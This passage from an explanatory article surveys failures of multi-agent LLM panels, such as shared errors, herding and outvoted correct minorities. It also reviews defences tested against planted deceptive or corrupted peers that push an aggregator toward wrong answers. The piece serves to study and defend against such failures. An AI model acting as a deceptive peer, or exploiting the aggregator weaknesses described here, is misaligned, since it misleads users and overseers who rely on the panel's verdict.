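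Discussion led to the right answer in one of their examples and the wrong answer in another. Asked for the distance to a quasar, Claude first calculated 6 gigaparsecs. When the other models disagreed, it rechecked the calculation and correctly changed its answer to 8, which the group accepted. Another question asked how many of six stars a telescope instrument could detect. Claude correctly answered two, because one star would be bright enough to overwhelm the detector. The other three models answered three, and the group chose Gemini's wrong answer for its supposedly more thorough reasoning.

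Tian and colleagues also changed what the models could see while voting. Normally, the models couldn't see who had written each answer or how the others had voted. When they could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and won 40.9% of the questions, up from 29.8%. The share of votes that ended in a tie rose from 14.1% to 23.2%.

Models herded more when votes were visible. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. Some models cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to support it. The comparison measured voting behaviour, not accuracy, but it suggests that an early visible vote for a wrong answer can have more influence than its one-in-four share.

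## Committees that agree on a wrong answer

Models that answer separately can't sway one another, but they can still make the same mistake. In one exam question, an infant is healthy at birth and falls ill after starting on baby food. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, in the roles of a paediatrician, a geneticist and a neonatologist, each diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from milk. The correct diagnosis was fructose intolerance. All three copies assumed that baby food had introduced lactose into the diet, but the infant would already have been getting lactose from milk, so galactosaemia would have caused illness much earlier.

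*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which three specialists made the same mistake and the aggregator repeated it, noting that "all three specialists" agreed. A majority vote would have returned the same answer. The specialists' mistakes were *correlated errors*, which several models make together because they share training, sources or premises.

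### Nine voters and a shared mistake

In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated how much a shared mistake lowers the accuracy of a vote. In their model, nine voters answer yes-or-no questions. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a bad document that all nine have read, makes each voter wrong 80% of the time.

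The majority is wrong when at least five of the nine are:

- under ordinary conditions: 1.96%
- during a shared failure: 98.04%
- overall: 0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%

Shared failures make the vote's error rate almost six times as high, even though they affect only 10% of cases. Voting still helps, since a single voter would be wrong 26% of the time, but adding voters hardly reduces the error further. A larger panel is wrong less often under ordinary conditions and more often during a shared failure, so the overall error never falls below 10%.

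### When to check unanimous verdicts first

Suppose a verifier that is wrong only 2% of the time can replace the panel's verdict, but the developer can use it on only about a quarter of cases. If the voters are independent, the close votes are the right ones to check, because a wide majority is much more reliable than a narrow one. If the voters share failures, the right choice depends on how badly a failure misleads them. This table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows how often the majority is wrong for each split of the votes.

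| Vote | Voters wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Voters wrong 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the right-hand column, unanimous verdicts are the least reliable. During a shared failure, all nine voters are wrong 0.9⁹ = 38.7% of the time, which is 3.87% of all cases. Under ordinary conditions, all nine are right 0.8⁹ = 13.4% of the time, which is 12.08% of all cases. Unanimous verdicts therefore occur in 15.95% of cases, and about 24% of them (3.87 / 15.95) are wrong.

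When voters are wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure, checking all the 5–4 and 6–3 votes lowers the overall error from 11.57% to 7.93%, while checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%. At 90%, random checks work better, lowering the error from 11.75% to 9.41%, compared with 9.98% for checking close votes. The best rule lowers it to 6.73% by checking every unanimous verdict first, then the 5–4 votes, and using the few remaining checks on 8–1 votes.

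The verifier also must not share the mistake. If it is always wrong during a shared failure, perhaps because it reads the same bad document, checking every case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without checks.

All these rates are assumptions, and a developer can't tell from the votes alone which column of the table applies. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest sampling cases with known answers from every vote split, including unanimous votes, and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong.

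### How often different models make the same mistake

A developer might choose models from different companies to avoid shared failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works, using answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 four-option exam questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

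On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for models that pick a wrong option at random. On the second, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more, but on the first leaderboard this added only 2.2 percentage points, while a typical increase in the accuracy of just one of the two models added about 5.5. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore have more errors in common than a panel of mediocre ones.

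Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. The models are also old now.

The agreement rate leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it counts the share in which both are the same wrong answer. Two independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of questions, and at least one would be wrong on 36%. With three equally tempting wrong options, their score would be a third of 4/36, or 3.7%. A score well above that points to a shared cause.

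*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three such models is equivalent to averaging only about 1.2 independent forecasters, by a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation.

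That comparison probably exaggerates the models' similarity. When an unlikely event happens, every good forecaster misses in the same direction, so even three perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation, since it was 0.78 on the 414 questions that passed a check for leaks.

### An audit of medical panels

The galactosaemia case comes from MedAgentAudit, a study of what goes wrong inside medical panels. Zhu, Gu and colleagues first published it in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested six systems on 100 questions from each of six datasets, three with text and three with medical images. They ran each system with four models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but all the agents in each case used the same model.

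The extra agents made little difference to the scores. Averaged over all the datasets and models, a single model was right 73.7% of the time, and the six systems between 70.2% and 74.3%.

To define the failures, the researchers had GPT-5.2 list the problems in 720 logs, and two clinical experts condensed its list into ten types. Two experts then separately looked for these types in new logs and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the main study, an auditor model (Gemini 3 Flash) looked for each type at fixed steps in every case, without affecting the panel's work.

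| Failure | What the auditor looked for | Share of cases | Flags that clinicians confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated initial views | A discussion step restates earlier views and adds or corrects nothing | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Authority bias | The deciding agent trusts a claim for its author's role or its impressive wording, and doesn't check it | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Suppressed correct minority | Someone gives the right answer, and the deciding agent keeps the majority's wrong one | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

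The 98.42% is high partly because a case counts if the failure appears at any step, so a case with many steps has many chances to count. Repeating a view is also harmless when the view is right, as it often was. The figure still shows that agreement at the end of a discussion rarely means anybody has looked at the evidence again.

The rates for authority bias and suppressed minorities cover only 10,056 cases. They exclude a system that decides by weighted vote and the questions that another system classified as easy enough for one agent. The 5.11% is a share of all 10,056 cases, including those with no disagreement, so we can't convert it into a rescue rate.

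The auditor's false positives probably inflate all three figures. To validate the auditor, Zhu, Gu and colleagues had three clinicians judge each of 400 steps, half of which it had flagged. By majority vote, the clinicians confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found failures in 6 of the 200 steps it had passed. If the same share of flags were wrong throughout the study, the rate for authority bias would be closer to 19% and the rate for suppressed minorities about 3.6%. These corrections are rough, because the clinicians judged single steps and the published rates are for whole cases. The clinicians also disagreed with each other quite often about these two types of failure.

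### A correct dissent, recorded and outvoted

One of the suppressed minorities was a copy of GLM-4.6V acting as a radiologist. The agents had to decide whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The radiology agent answered yes and pointed out a possible mass effect, meaning that something might be pressing on the brain. The cardiology and internal medicine agents called the ventricles normal.

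The aggregator recorded the disagreement and noted that imaging expertise was relevant, but it answered no because two of the three agents had answered no. The correct answer was yes. All three clinicians who reviewed the case confirmed that the panel had suppressed a correct minority.

A majority vote would have made the same error, so here the aggregator did no better than counting votes. Deferring to the radiologist would have given the right answer, but as a general policy that is authority bias. In another case, about a pelvic scan, two specialists held to one answer and the aggregator switched to the other because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". The auditor flagged that as a failure too. By the auditor's standard, the aggregator should have looked at the scan again in both cases.

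Authority bias became more common in later rounds. The auditor found it in 35.30% of the aggregators' first summaries, 63.23% of the second and 68.75% of the third. But the first figure comes from 4,802 summaries and the last from 96. Most panels stopped after one round because they agreed, so the later rounds consist largely of difficult cases. The rate also rose within one system, MedAgents, from 42.4% to 72.1%, so a changing mix of systems can't fully explain the increase. Still, the figures don't show that another round of discussion makes an aggregator more deferential on the same case.

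### Why debate can settle on the majority's mistake

A theoretical result suggests that further discussion would help little. Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu proved in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) that a debate among models with similar abilities, or similar answers, can converge on the majority's opinion. If that opinion comes from a misconception in the models' shared training data, the debate is likely to end with that wrong answer.

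In their framework, a model treats the other models' answers as further evidence about the question. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer four times the probability of the wrong one, and each answer it receives doubles the odds of whatever that answer supports. After one right answer and four wrong ones, the odds in favour of the right answer are 4 × 2 ÷ 2⁴ = 1/2, so the model now gives the wrong answer twice the probability of the right one.

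If the four wrong answers all came from one misconception, together they should count as about one answer. The odds would then be 4 × 2 ÷ 2 = 4, and the model would keep its answer. But the model has no record of where the other answers came from, and answers from four similar models may express the same misconception in four different ways.

This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding that discussion leaves average accuracy roughly unchanged, since debates that start with a correct majority can offset those that start with a wrong one.

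### When most of the panel is corrupted

Liu, Du and colleagues prove in *The Consensus Trap* (2026) that no way of counting the answers can solve this problem. Their theorem covers every rule, random or not, that uses only the final answers and treats all models and all options alike. If such a rule picks the right answer more than half the time whenever a minority of the models give the same wrong answer, it picks the right answer less than half the time when a slight majority do.

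The lease example shows why. Suppose three models answer B and two answer A. If A is right, three models are wrong, and if B is right, two are. The rule receives the same five letters in both cases, so it must give the same response. To be right when two models are faulty, it must favour B, but then it fails when three are faulty.

A rule can fall outside the theorem if it uses more information than the letters. It might weight models by their past results or use their reasoning. An aggregator uses their reasoning, but only after the models have committed to an answer. Liu, Du and colleagues propose combining the reasoning earlier. Their agents take turns writing one shared answer, each adding up to 100 tokens (about 75 words) before the next continues. An agent can correct a mistake partway through the argument, and the others then build on the correction. The system writes five such answers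 and takes a vote among them.

The tests ran five open models on six sets of mathematics and logic problems. Each panel had five copies of one model. The corrupted copies received a note claiming that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. This table shows the results for two of the models on algebra questions.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Llama 3.3 70B, vote | Llama 3.3 70B, taking turns | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, vote | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, taking turns |
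|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 81.5% | 85.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 68.5% | 17.2% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 46.9% | 9.4% | 35.9% |

Across all models and problems, taking turns beat the vote by 25.1 points when three or four agents were corrupted. When only one or two were corrupted, the average difference was 0.1 points, but that average includes large differences in both directions, such as the 17-point loss in the table. Every agent can write in the shared text, including those in a wrong minority. With one corrupted agent, the average difference was about zero, so a developer who expects no more than one has little reason to give up the simpler vote.

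Ordinary debate, in which the agents exchange complete answers, helped much less. It scored 4.0 points higher than the vote when most agents were corrupted, but 5.2 points lower when a minority were.

Taking turns works if the honest agents improve the text by more than the corrupted ones damage it. Liu, Du and colleagues tested this with Llama on 32 questions, measuring after each turn how strongly the text favoured the right answer over the planted one. On a logarithmic scale, an honest turn added 0.352 on average and a corrupted turn subtracted 0.047, so a round with two honest agents and three corrupted ones produced a net gain of about 0.56.

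Perhaps the corrupted turns did so little damage because these agents weren't trying to deceive. They had been given a misleading tip, but they often followed sound reasoning once it appeared in the text. A peer instructed to sabotage the argument could be much harder to overcome. When a stricter note ordered the agents to choose the wrong answer, the method still helped, but how much depended on the model. The problems also all had answers that an agent could check by working through them. And the method needs at least one member that reasons correctly, which the panel in the galactosaemia case didn't have.

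## Ways to limit one peer's influence

Removing the deceptive response from Wolf and colleagues' most vulnerable panel raised its accuracy from 44.3% to 89.4%, but the researchers knew which response to remove. Because a system in actual use lacks that information, a defence has to either work out which peer is wrong or make the final answer depend less on any one peer.

### Running the aggregator on subsets

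*Dropout & Vote*, one of Wolf and colleagues' defences, runs the aggregator on every possible subset of the responses and returns the most common answer. It borrows from how Venice chose its doge (duke), alternating votes with random draws so that no family could control the result.

Three responses have seven non-empty subsets. If one response is deceptive, three subsets contain only honest responses, three mix honest and deceptive ones, and one contains only the deceptive response. Suppose the aggregator is always right when given only honest responses. The right answer then has three of the seven votes and needs one more for a majority, so it loses only if the deceptive response misleads the aggregator in all three mixed subsets. If each mixed subset misleads the aggregator independently with probability p, the final answer is right with probability 1 − p³.

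On the hardest reading test, the undefended aggregator was wrong 56% of the time, so the formula predicts an accuracy of about 82%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. The same deceptive text appears in all three mixed subsets, so an argument that works once will probably work again. Some honest hints were also too vague to lead the aggregator to the right answer, even without a deceptive response.

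The number of aggregator runs roughly doubles with each added peer, from 7 for three peers to 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The method also requires answers that code can count, and it assumes that fewer than half of the peers are deceptive. Even below that limit, it weakens quickly. With two deceptive peers out of five, only 7 of the 31 subsets are free of them, so the right answer needs at least nine more votes from the other 24 to be sure of winning.

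### Deleting the smaller cluster

*Cluster & Filter* needs only one run of the aggregator. An embedding model turns each peer's response into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the responses into two groups, keeping the numbers within each group as close together as it can. The system deletes the smaller group, and the aggregator reads the rest.

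Wolf and colleagues also tried two variants. *Dropout & Cluster* applies the filter to the seven answers that the aggregator writes from the subsets, then runs the aggregator again on those that remain. *Cluster & Prompt* keeps every response and only shows the aggregator which group each one belongs to.

This table shows accuracy on the reading test when each peer had only part of the passage and the deceptive peer had not seen the first layer's responses. An opposer argues against the right answer, and a promoter only argues for a wrong one.

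| Aggregator and deceptive peer | No defence | Dropout & Vote | Dropout & Cluster | Cluster & Prompt | Cluster & Filter | All peers honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, opposer | 44% | 61% | 80% | 55% | 82% | 92% |
| Mixtral, promoter | 70% | 85% | 94% | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 70B, opposer | 69% | 82% | 90% | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 70B, promoter | 83% | 90% | 95% | 88% | 95% | 97% |

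In the top row, the filter recovered about 38 of the 45 points that the researchers gained by removing the deceptive response themselves. Labelling the groups helped much less than deleting one, so the aggregator must often have followed the deceptive argument even when the prompt separated it from the other responses. On the open-ended AlpacaEval questions, where a deceptive Llama 405B had cut the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, the filter raised it to 50.2%.

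The tests favored the filter because each panel had one deceptive peer and two honest ones with the same correct answer marked in their prompts, so the odd one out was always the deceptive peer. In ordinary use, k-means still forms two groups when all three peers are honest, and the filter then discards a sound response.

The filter can also delete the only correct answer. Suppose the amendment in the lease did apply to the flat with the burst pipe, so that the lone answer B, the tenant, is correct. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose each answer here is represented by just one, with the four landlord answers at 1, 2, 2 and 3 and the tenant answer at 9. The most compact division puts the landlord answers in one group and the tenant answer in another, so the filter deletes the tenant answer. The aggregator then reads four explanations of why the landlord pays and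 nothing about the amendment.

The five positions could be exactly the same if the fifth model had misread the amendment, so the filter can't tell whether that model read it correctly. If the filter always deletes the minority position, the system behaves much like a majority vote, which helps only if the aggregator would otherwise do worse than the vote. When code can count the answers, a developer can get the same result by voting. The filter is more useful for long reports, where there are no short answers to count.

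### Judging the point where the reasoning splits

AgentAuditor, the method that Yang and colleagues compared with a plain judge model, is meant to preserve a correct answer that only a minority of peers give. It looks for where the peers begin to disagree and asks a model which side has the better evidence there.

A program first splits each peer's reasoning into short steps. It then merges steps with similar meanings, which turns the separate arguments into a tree that forks wherever they diverge. At each fork, the auditor model receives the problem, the last few shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks them for wrong facts, faulty logic, ignored conditions and unsupported assumptions, and picks a branch. It repeats this at later forks until it reaches a final answer.

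In one word problem about pizza, one branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes. Another added someone called Kate to the number of people, although nothing in the problem supported this. The auditor rejected both and chose the minority's answer, which was right.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. The right branch sometimes had more supporters and sometimes fewer, so the auditor couldn't do well just by following the larger group. The results in this table are averages over four multi-agent systems.

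| Questions | Majority vote | Judge model | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.7% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| Contest mathematics (AMC) | 17.8% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | 55.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3% | 67.6% | 69.7% |

On average, AgentAuditor beat the vote by 3.2 points and the judge by 3.7. Some of its lead over the judge may come from the training rather than the tree.

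On school mathematics, AgentAuditor overturned 2.7% of correct majorities, and the judge overturned 10.4%. When only a minority was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65.4% of the time, and the judge 6.7%. On the AMC problems, AgentAuditor overturned 8.3% of correct majorities and found 81.8% of the correct minority answers, while the judge found 72.7%. These AMC percentages would fit 12 problems where the majority was right and 11 where only a minority was. If so, AgentAuditor's nine-point lead on minority answers comes from one problem.

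The auditor reads excerpts instead of whole arguments, so it used 973 tokens per question, compared with the judge's 1,762. The auditor's figure excludes the compute used to train it. The gains were also smaller with stronger peers. On school mathematics, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5 7B. Both are small models from 2024.

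AgentAuditor has no correct reasoning to select if every peer makes the same mistake. A bad choice at an early fork can also cut off the right answer, although the system can keep several branches open by using more computation. Yang and colleagues tested it on ordinary mistakes, not deception. They warn that false evidence can look plausible when the auditor has no outside source to check it against. For example, an invented lease clause could pass because logic and arithmetic alone would not expose it.

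### Adding objections and an inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two defenses against the faulty agents they had planted. The *Challenger* is an addition to every agent's instructions that lets the agent question the messages it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on.

They tested both on Self-collaboration, a three-agent chain for writing code, and on Camel, a pair of agents that exchange messages. This table gives the chain's scores on 164 programming problems.

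| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a recovery of "up to 96.4%" of the errors, a figure that comes from the middle row of this table. Faulty instructions lowered the chain's score by 32.9 points, and the two defences together recovered 31.7 of those points, or 96.4%. This is the best result for one system, on one task, with GPT-3.5, and it measures the share of the lost score that was recovered, not the share of errors the Inspector caught. With altered messages, the two defences recovered 93% of the loss, and the Inspector alone recovered 76%.

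An inspector requires at least one more model call per message, and it can make mistakes. One that corrects 90% of wrong messages but introduces errors into 2% of right ones would cut the share of wrong messages from 20% to 3.6%, but would raise it from 1% to 2.1%. In Huang and colleagues' tests with no faulty models, the inspector did no harm, but the Challenger instructions lowered the score by 1.6 points.

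Another of their examples suggests how an inspector might fail. The other agents noticed the error in a piece of code when it had no comment, but accepted the code when a comment said that someone had already fixed the bug. An inspector running on the same model could be misled by the same comment.

An inspector that rewrites every message also has more power than any one peer, so a faulty inspector could do more damage than the peer it is meant to catch. If a panel of separate models uses the Challenger, the models no longer judge independently, because they have to read one another's messages to object to them.

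### Weighting peers by their record or their agreement

The best weighted vote in Ai and colleagues' paper requires knowing each model's accuracy. This normally means testing the models on questions with known answers, but they also show how to estimate accuracy from how often the models agree.

Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the models make independent errors. Let a model's edge be a = 2x − 1, where x is its accuracy, so that a model that guesses has an edge of 0 and a perfect one has an edge of 1. Two models agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2.

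Say that models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 58%, and models 2 and 3 on 56%. Then a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.12, so

a₁² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64

Model 1's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 90%. The same steps give 80% for model 2 and 60% for model 3, even though no one has graded any answers. The calculation assumes that the models do better than guessing, because three models that were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with each other just as often as these three do.

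Ai and colleagues extend this to more models and answer options by searching for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement. In a second method, they combine the answers with a provisional rule and then score each model against the combined answers. Both methods add little work beyond collecting the models' answers, but they need a large batch of questions.

With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, using the estimated weights instead of a plain vote raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU. It also raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies the dataset marks as better. The best single model still scored higher on MMLU, at 91.0%.

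The weights gave only modest protection against weak peers. When Ai and colleagues added four weaker models to the four models above, accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points with the plain vote and by 1.7 to 1.9 points with the weighted votes. The weights also did little against shared errors. On questions where at least two of the four stronger models chose the same wrong option, the plain vote was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%.

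Shared errors also distort the weights. Models that make the same mistakes often agree, so the method can overrate them and underrate a better model that makes different mistakes.

A peer that always gives false answers is easier to handle, because it rarely agrees with the accurate peers. In the five-peer panel with one such member, giving that member no weight raises the vote's accuracy from 81.9% to 89.6%, if a coin toss settles ties. A peer that gives false answers only on a few important questions is harder to handle, because it keeps its good record and therefore its weight.

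A running record can react to changes. Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, update each model's scores after every question:

new score = α × latest result + (1 − α) × old score

The latest result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how fast the score changes. Suppose a peer with a score of 0.9 starts getting everything wrong. Its score falls below 0.5 after three questions if α is 0.2, and after twelve if α is 0.05. But a higher α also makes a good peer's score drop further after a few unlucky mistakes.

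ORCH has three models analyse each question, then uses another model call to merge their analyses. A record of each model's past accuracy, speed, cost and technical failures helps to choose which model divides up the question and which merges the analyses. On 300 MMLU questions, the gain from using this record was not statistically significant. Keeping the record also requires finding out whether past answers were right, so Zhou and Chan recommend it mainly for benchmarks or for settings where feedback arrives later.

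### Comparing the hypotheses systematically

Another approach keeps the single decision-maker but changes how it reasons. *AgentCDM*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, adapts the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Heuer described for intelligence analysts in 1999. The deciding model lists the possible answers and gathers the evidence from the peers' responses. It then marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each answer.

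After checking the grid for bias, the model provisionally picks the answer with the least evidence against it, even if another answer has more evidence for it. It then tries to refute that choice, and finally explains why it rejected the others.

In the lease example, four peers quote the repairs clause, which supports the landlord answer and contradicts the tenant answer. The grid can keep those four quotations from counting as more than one piece of evidence. The fifth peer cites an amendment that contradicts the landlord answer. The outcome depends on whether the amendment applies to this flat, which the aggregator can check only if it has the lease.

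A deceptive peer could exploit the same rule. If it invents three clauses that contradict the landlord answer, that answer will have three pieces of evidence against it, while the tenant answer will have only one.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 7B, to use this procedure. They first rewarded it for right answers and for following the steps explicitly, then gradually replaced the full instructions with a shorter version. This table averages the results over panels from five different models, each of which supplied five answers per question.

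| Questions | Most common answer | Decider without the procedure | Same decider with the procedure | Trained AgentCDM decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4% | 68.9% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.9% | 48.6% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.4% | 79.9% | 82.9% | 88.4% |

The instructions alone helped on two benchmarks but not on MMLU-Pro, the hardest. Most of the improvement came with training. The trained model may have learned to answer the questions itself as well as to judge other models' answers. With answers from GPT-4, the strongest peer, the trained decider scored 71.0% on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4 as an ordinary decider scored 71.2%.

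Stopping training after the first stage gave 49.4% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.5% for a plain prompt, so following the steps rigidly seems to do harm. Adding more answers from GPT-4 improved the result, but adding more from the weak Mistral 7B made it worse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AgentCDM assumes cooperative peers and depends on the quality of their hypotheses.

### Replacing a faulty peer

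A system can also replace a peer it has found to be faulty. In the five-peer panel, replacing the member that is always wrong with one that is right 80% of the time restores the vote's accuracy to 94.2%, whereas ignoring that member gives 89.6%.

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system that divides a task among agents and reassigns the work of any that fail. Its plan lists each subtask and the skill it needs. When an agent fails, the system gives its subtask to a teammate with the same skill, or recruits another agent if there is none. The team keeps the finished subtasks, so it doesn't have to start again. One version has an orchestrator that judges after each subtask whether a sub-agent's answers are reasonable and whether to replace it.

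The test of PANDA used GPT-5.4-mini and questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. In each task, one faulty agent always returned an unrelated search result. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers when every agent could search all the pages and when each could search only half of them.

| System | All pages, no fault | All pages, one faulty agent | Half the pages, no fault | Half the pages, one faulty agent |
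|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 42.5% | 45.0% | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| AgentNet | 67.5% | 1.0% | 43.5% | 22.5% |
| Internet of Agents | 72.5% | 24.5% | 62.0% | 11.0% |
| PANDA with an orchestrator | 66.5% | 64.0% | 45.5% | 49.5% |

PANDA's scores barely fell when an agent was faulty, while the others' scores fell sharply in most cases. Two of the scores rose, so differences of a few points mean little.

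An unrelated search result is about the easiest fault to notice. Laws and Nita-Rotaru didn't test an agent that returned a plausible wrong answer. An orchestrator that accepts such an answer has no reason to replace the agent that gave it, and might even replace an honest agent that disagrees. A replacement that runs on the same model may also repeat the mistake.

PANDA can send one subtask to several agents at once, but in its basic form it accepts the first successful response and cancels the rest. This protects against crashes, but a fast, wrong agent can determine the subtask's result because PANDA discards the other answers that could have exposed the error.

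### Matching the defence to the threat

Developers can combine these defences with access to the source, a trained aggregator or extra checks on selected votes. The table compares how they handle three threats. Entries with "should" or "may" are inferred from how a defence works, because the experiments above didn't test that case.

| Defence | One deceptive peer | One honest but weak peer | A wrong majority |
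|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets and a vote | Helps: 44% to 61% on the hardest reading test | Should help if the other peers are right | Should fail, because few subsets exclude the majority |
| Cluster filter | Helps: 44% to 82% on the same test | Should help, but may delete useful material | Should fail, because it deletes the correct minority |
| AgentAuditor | May miss an invented fact | Should help if the error shows in the reasoning | Helps if some peer reasons correctly: 65% of such cases on school mathematics |
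| Challenger and Inspector | Helps: together they recovered 93% to 96% of the loss in one coding system | Should help if the inspector is the better model | May help if the inspector doesn't share the mistake |
| Weights from past results | Should stop a constant liar, but not one that rarely lies | Should help if the record is accurate | Should help only if the minority has a much better record |
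| Weights from agreement | Should stop a constant liar, but not one that rarely lies | Helps slightly | Helps little: 17% to 25% on questions with a shared error |
| AgentCDM | May fail, because it assumes cooperative peers | Should help, though many weak answers made results worse | May help if some peer proposes the right answer |
| PANDA's replacement of agents | Should help only if the orchestrator notices the deception | Should help if a better agent is available | May replace the honest dissenter |
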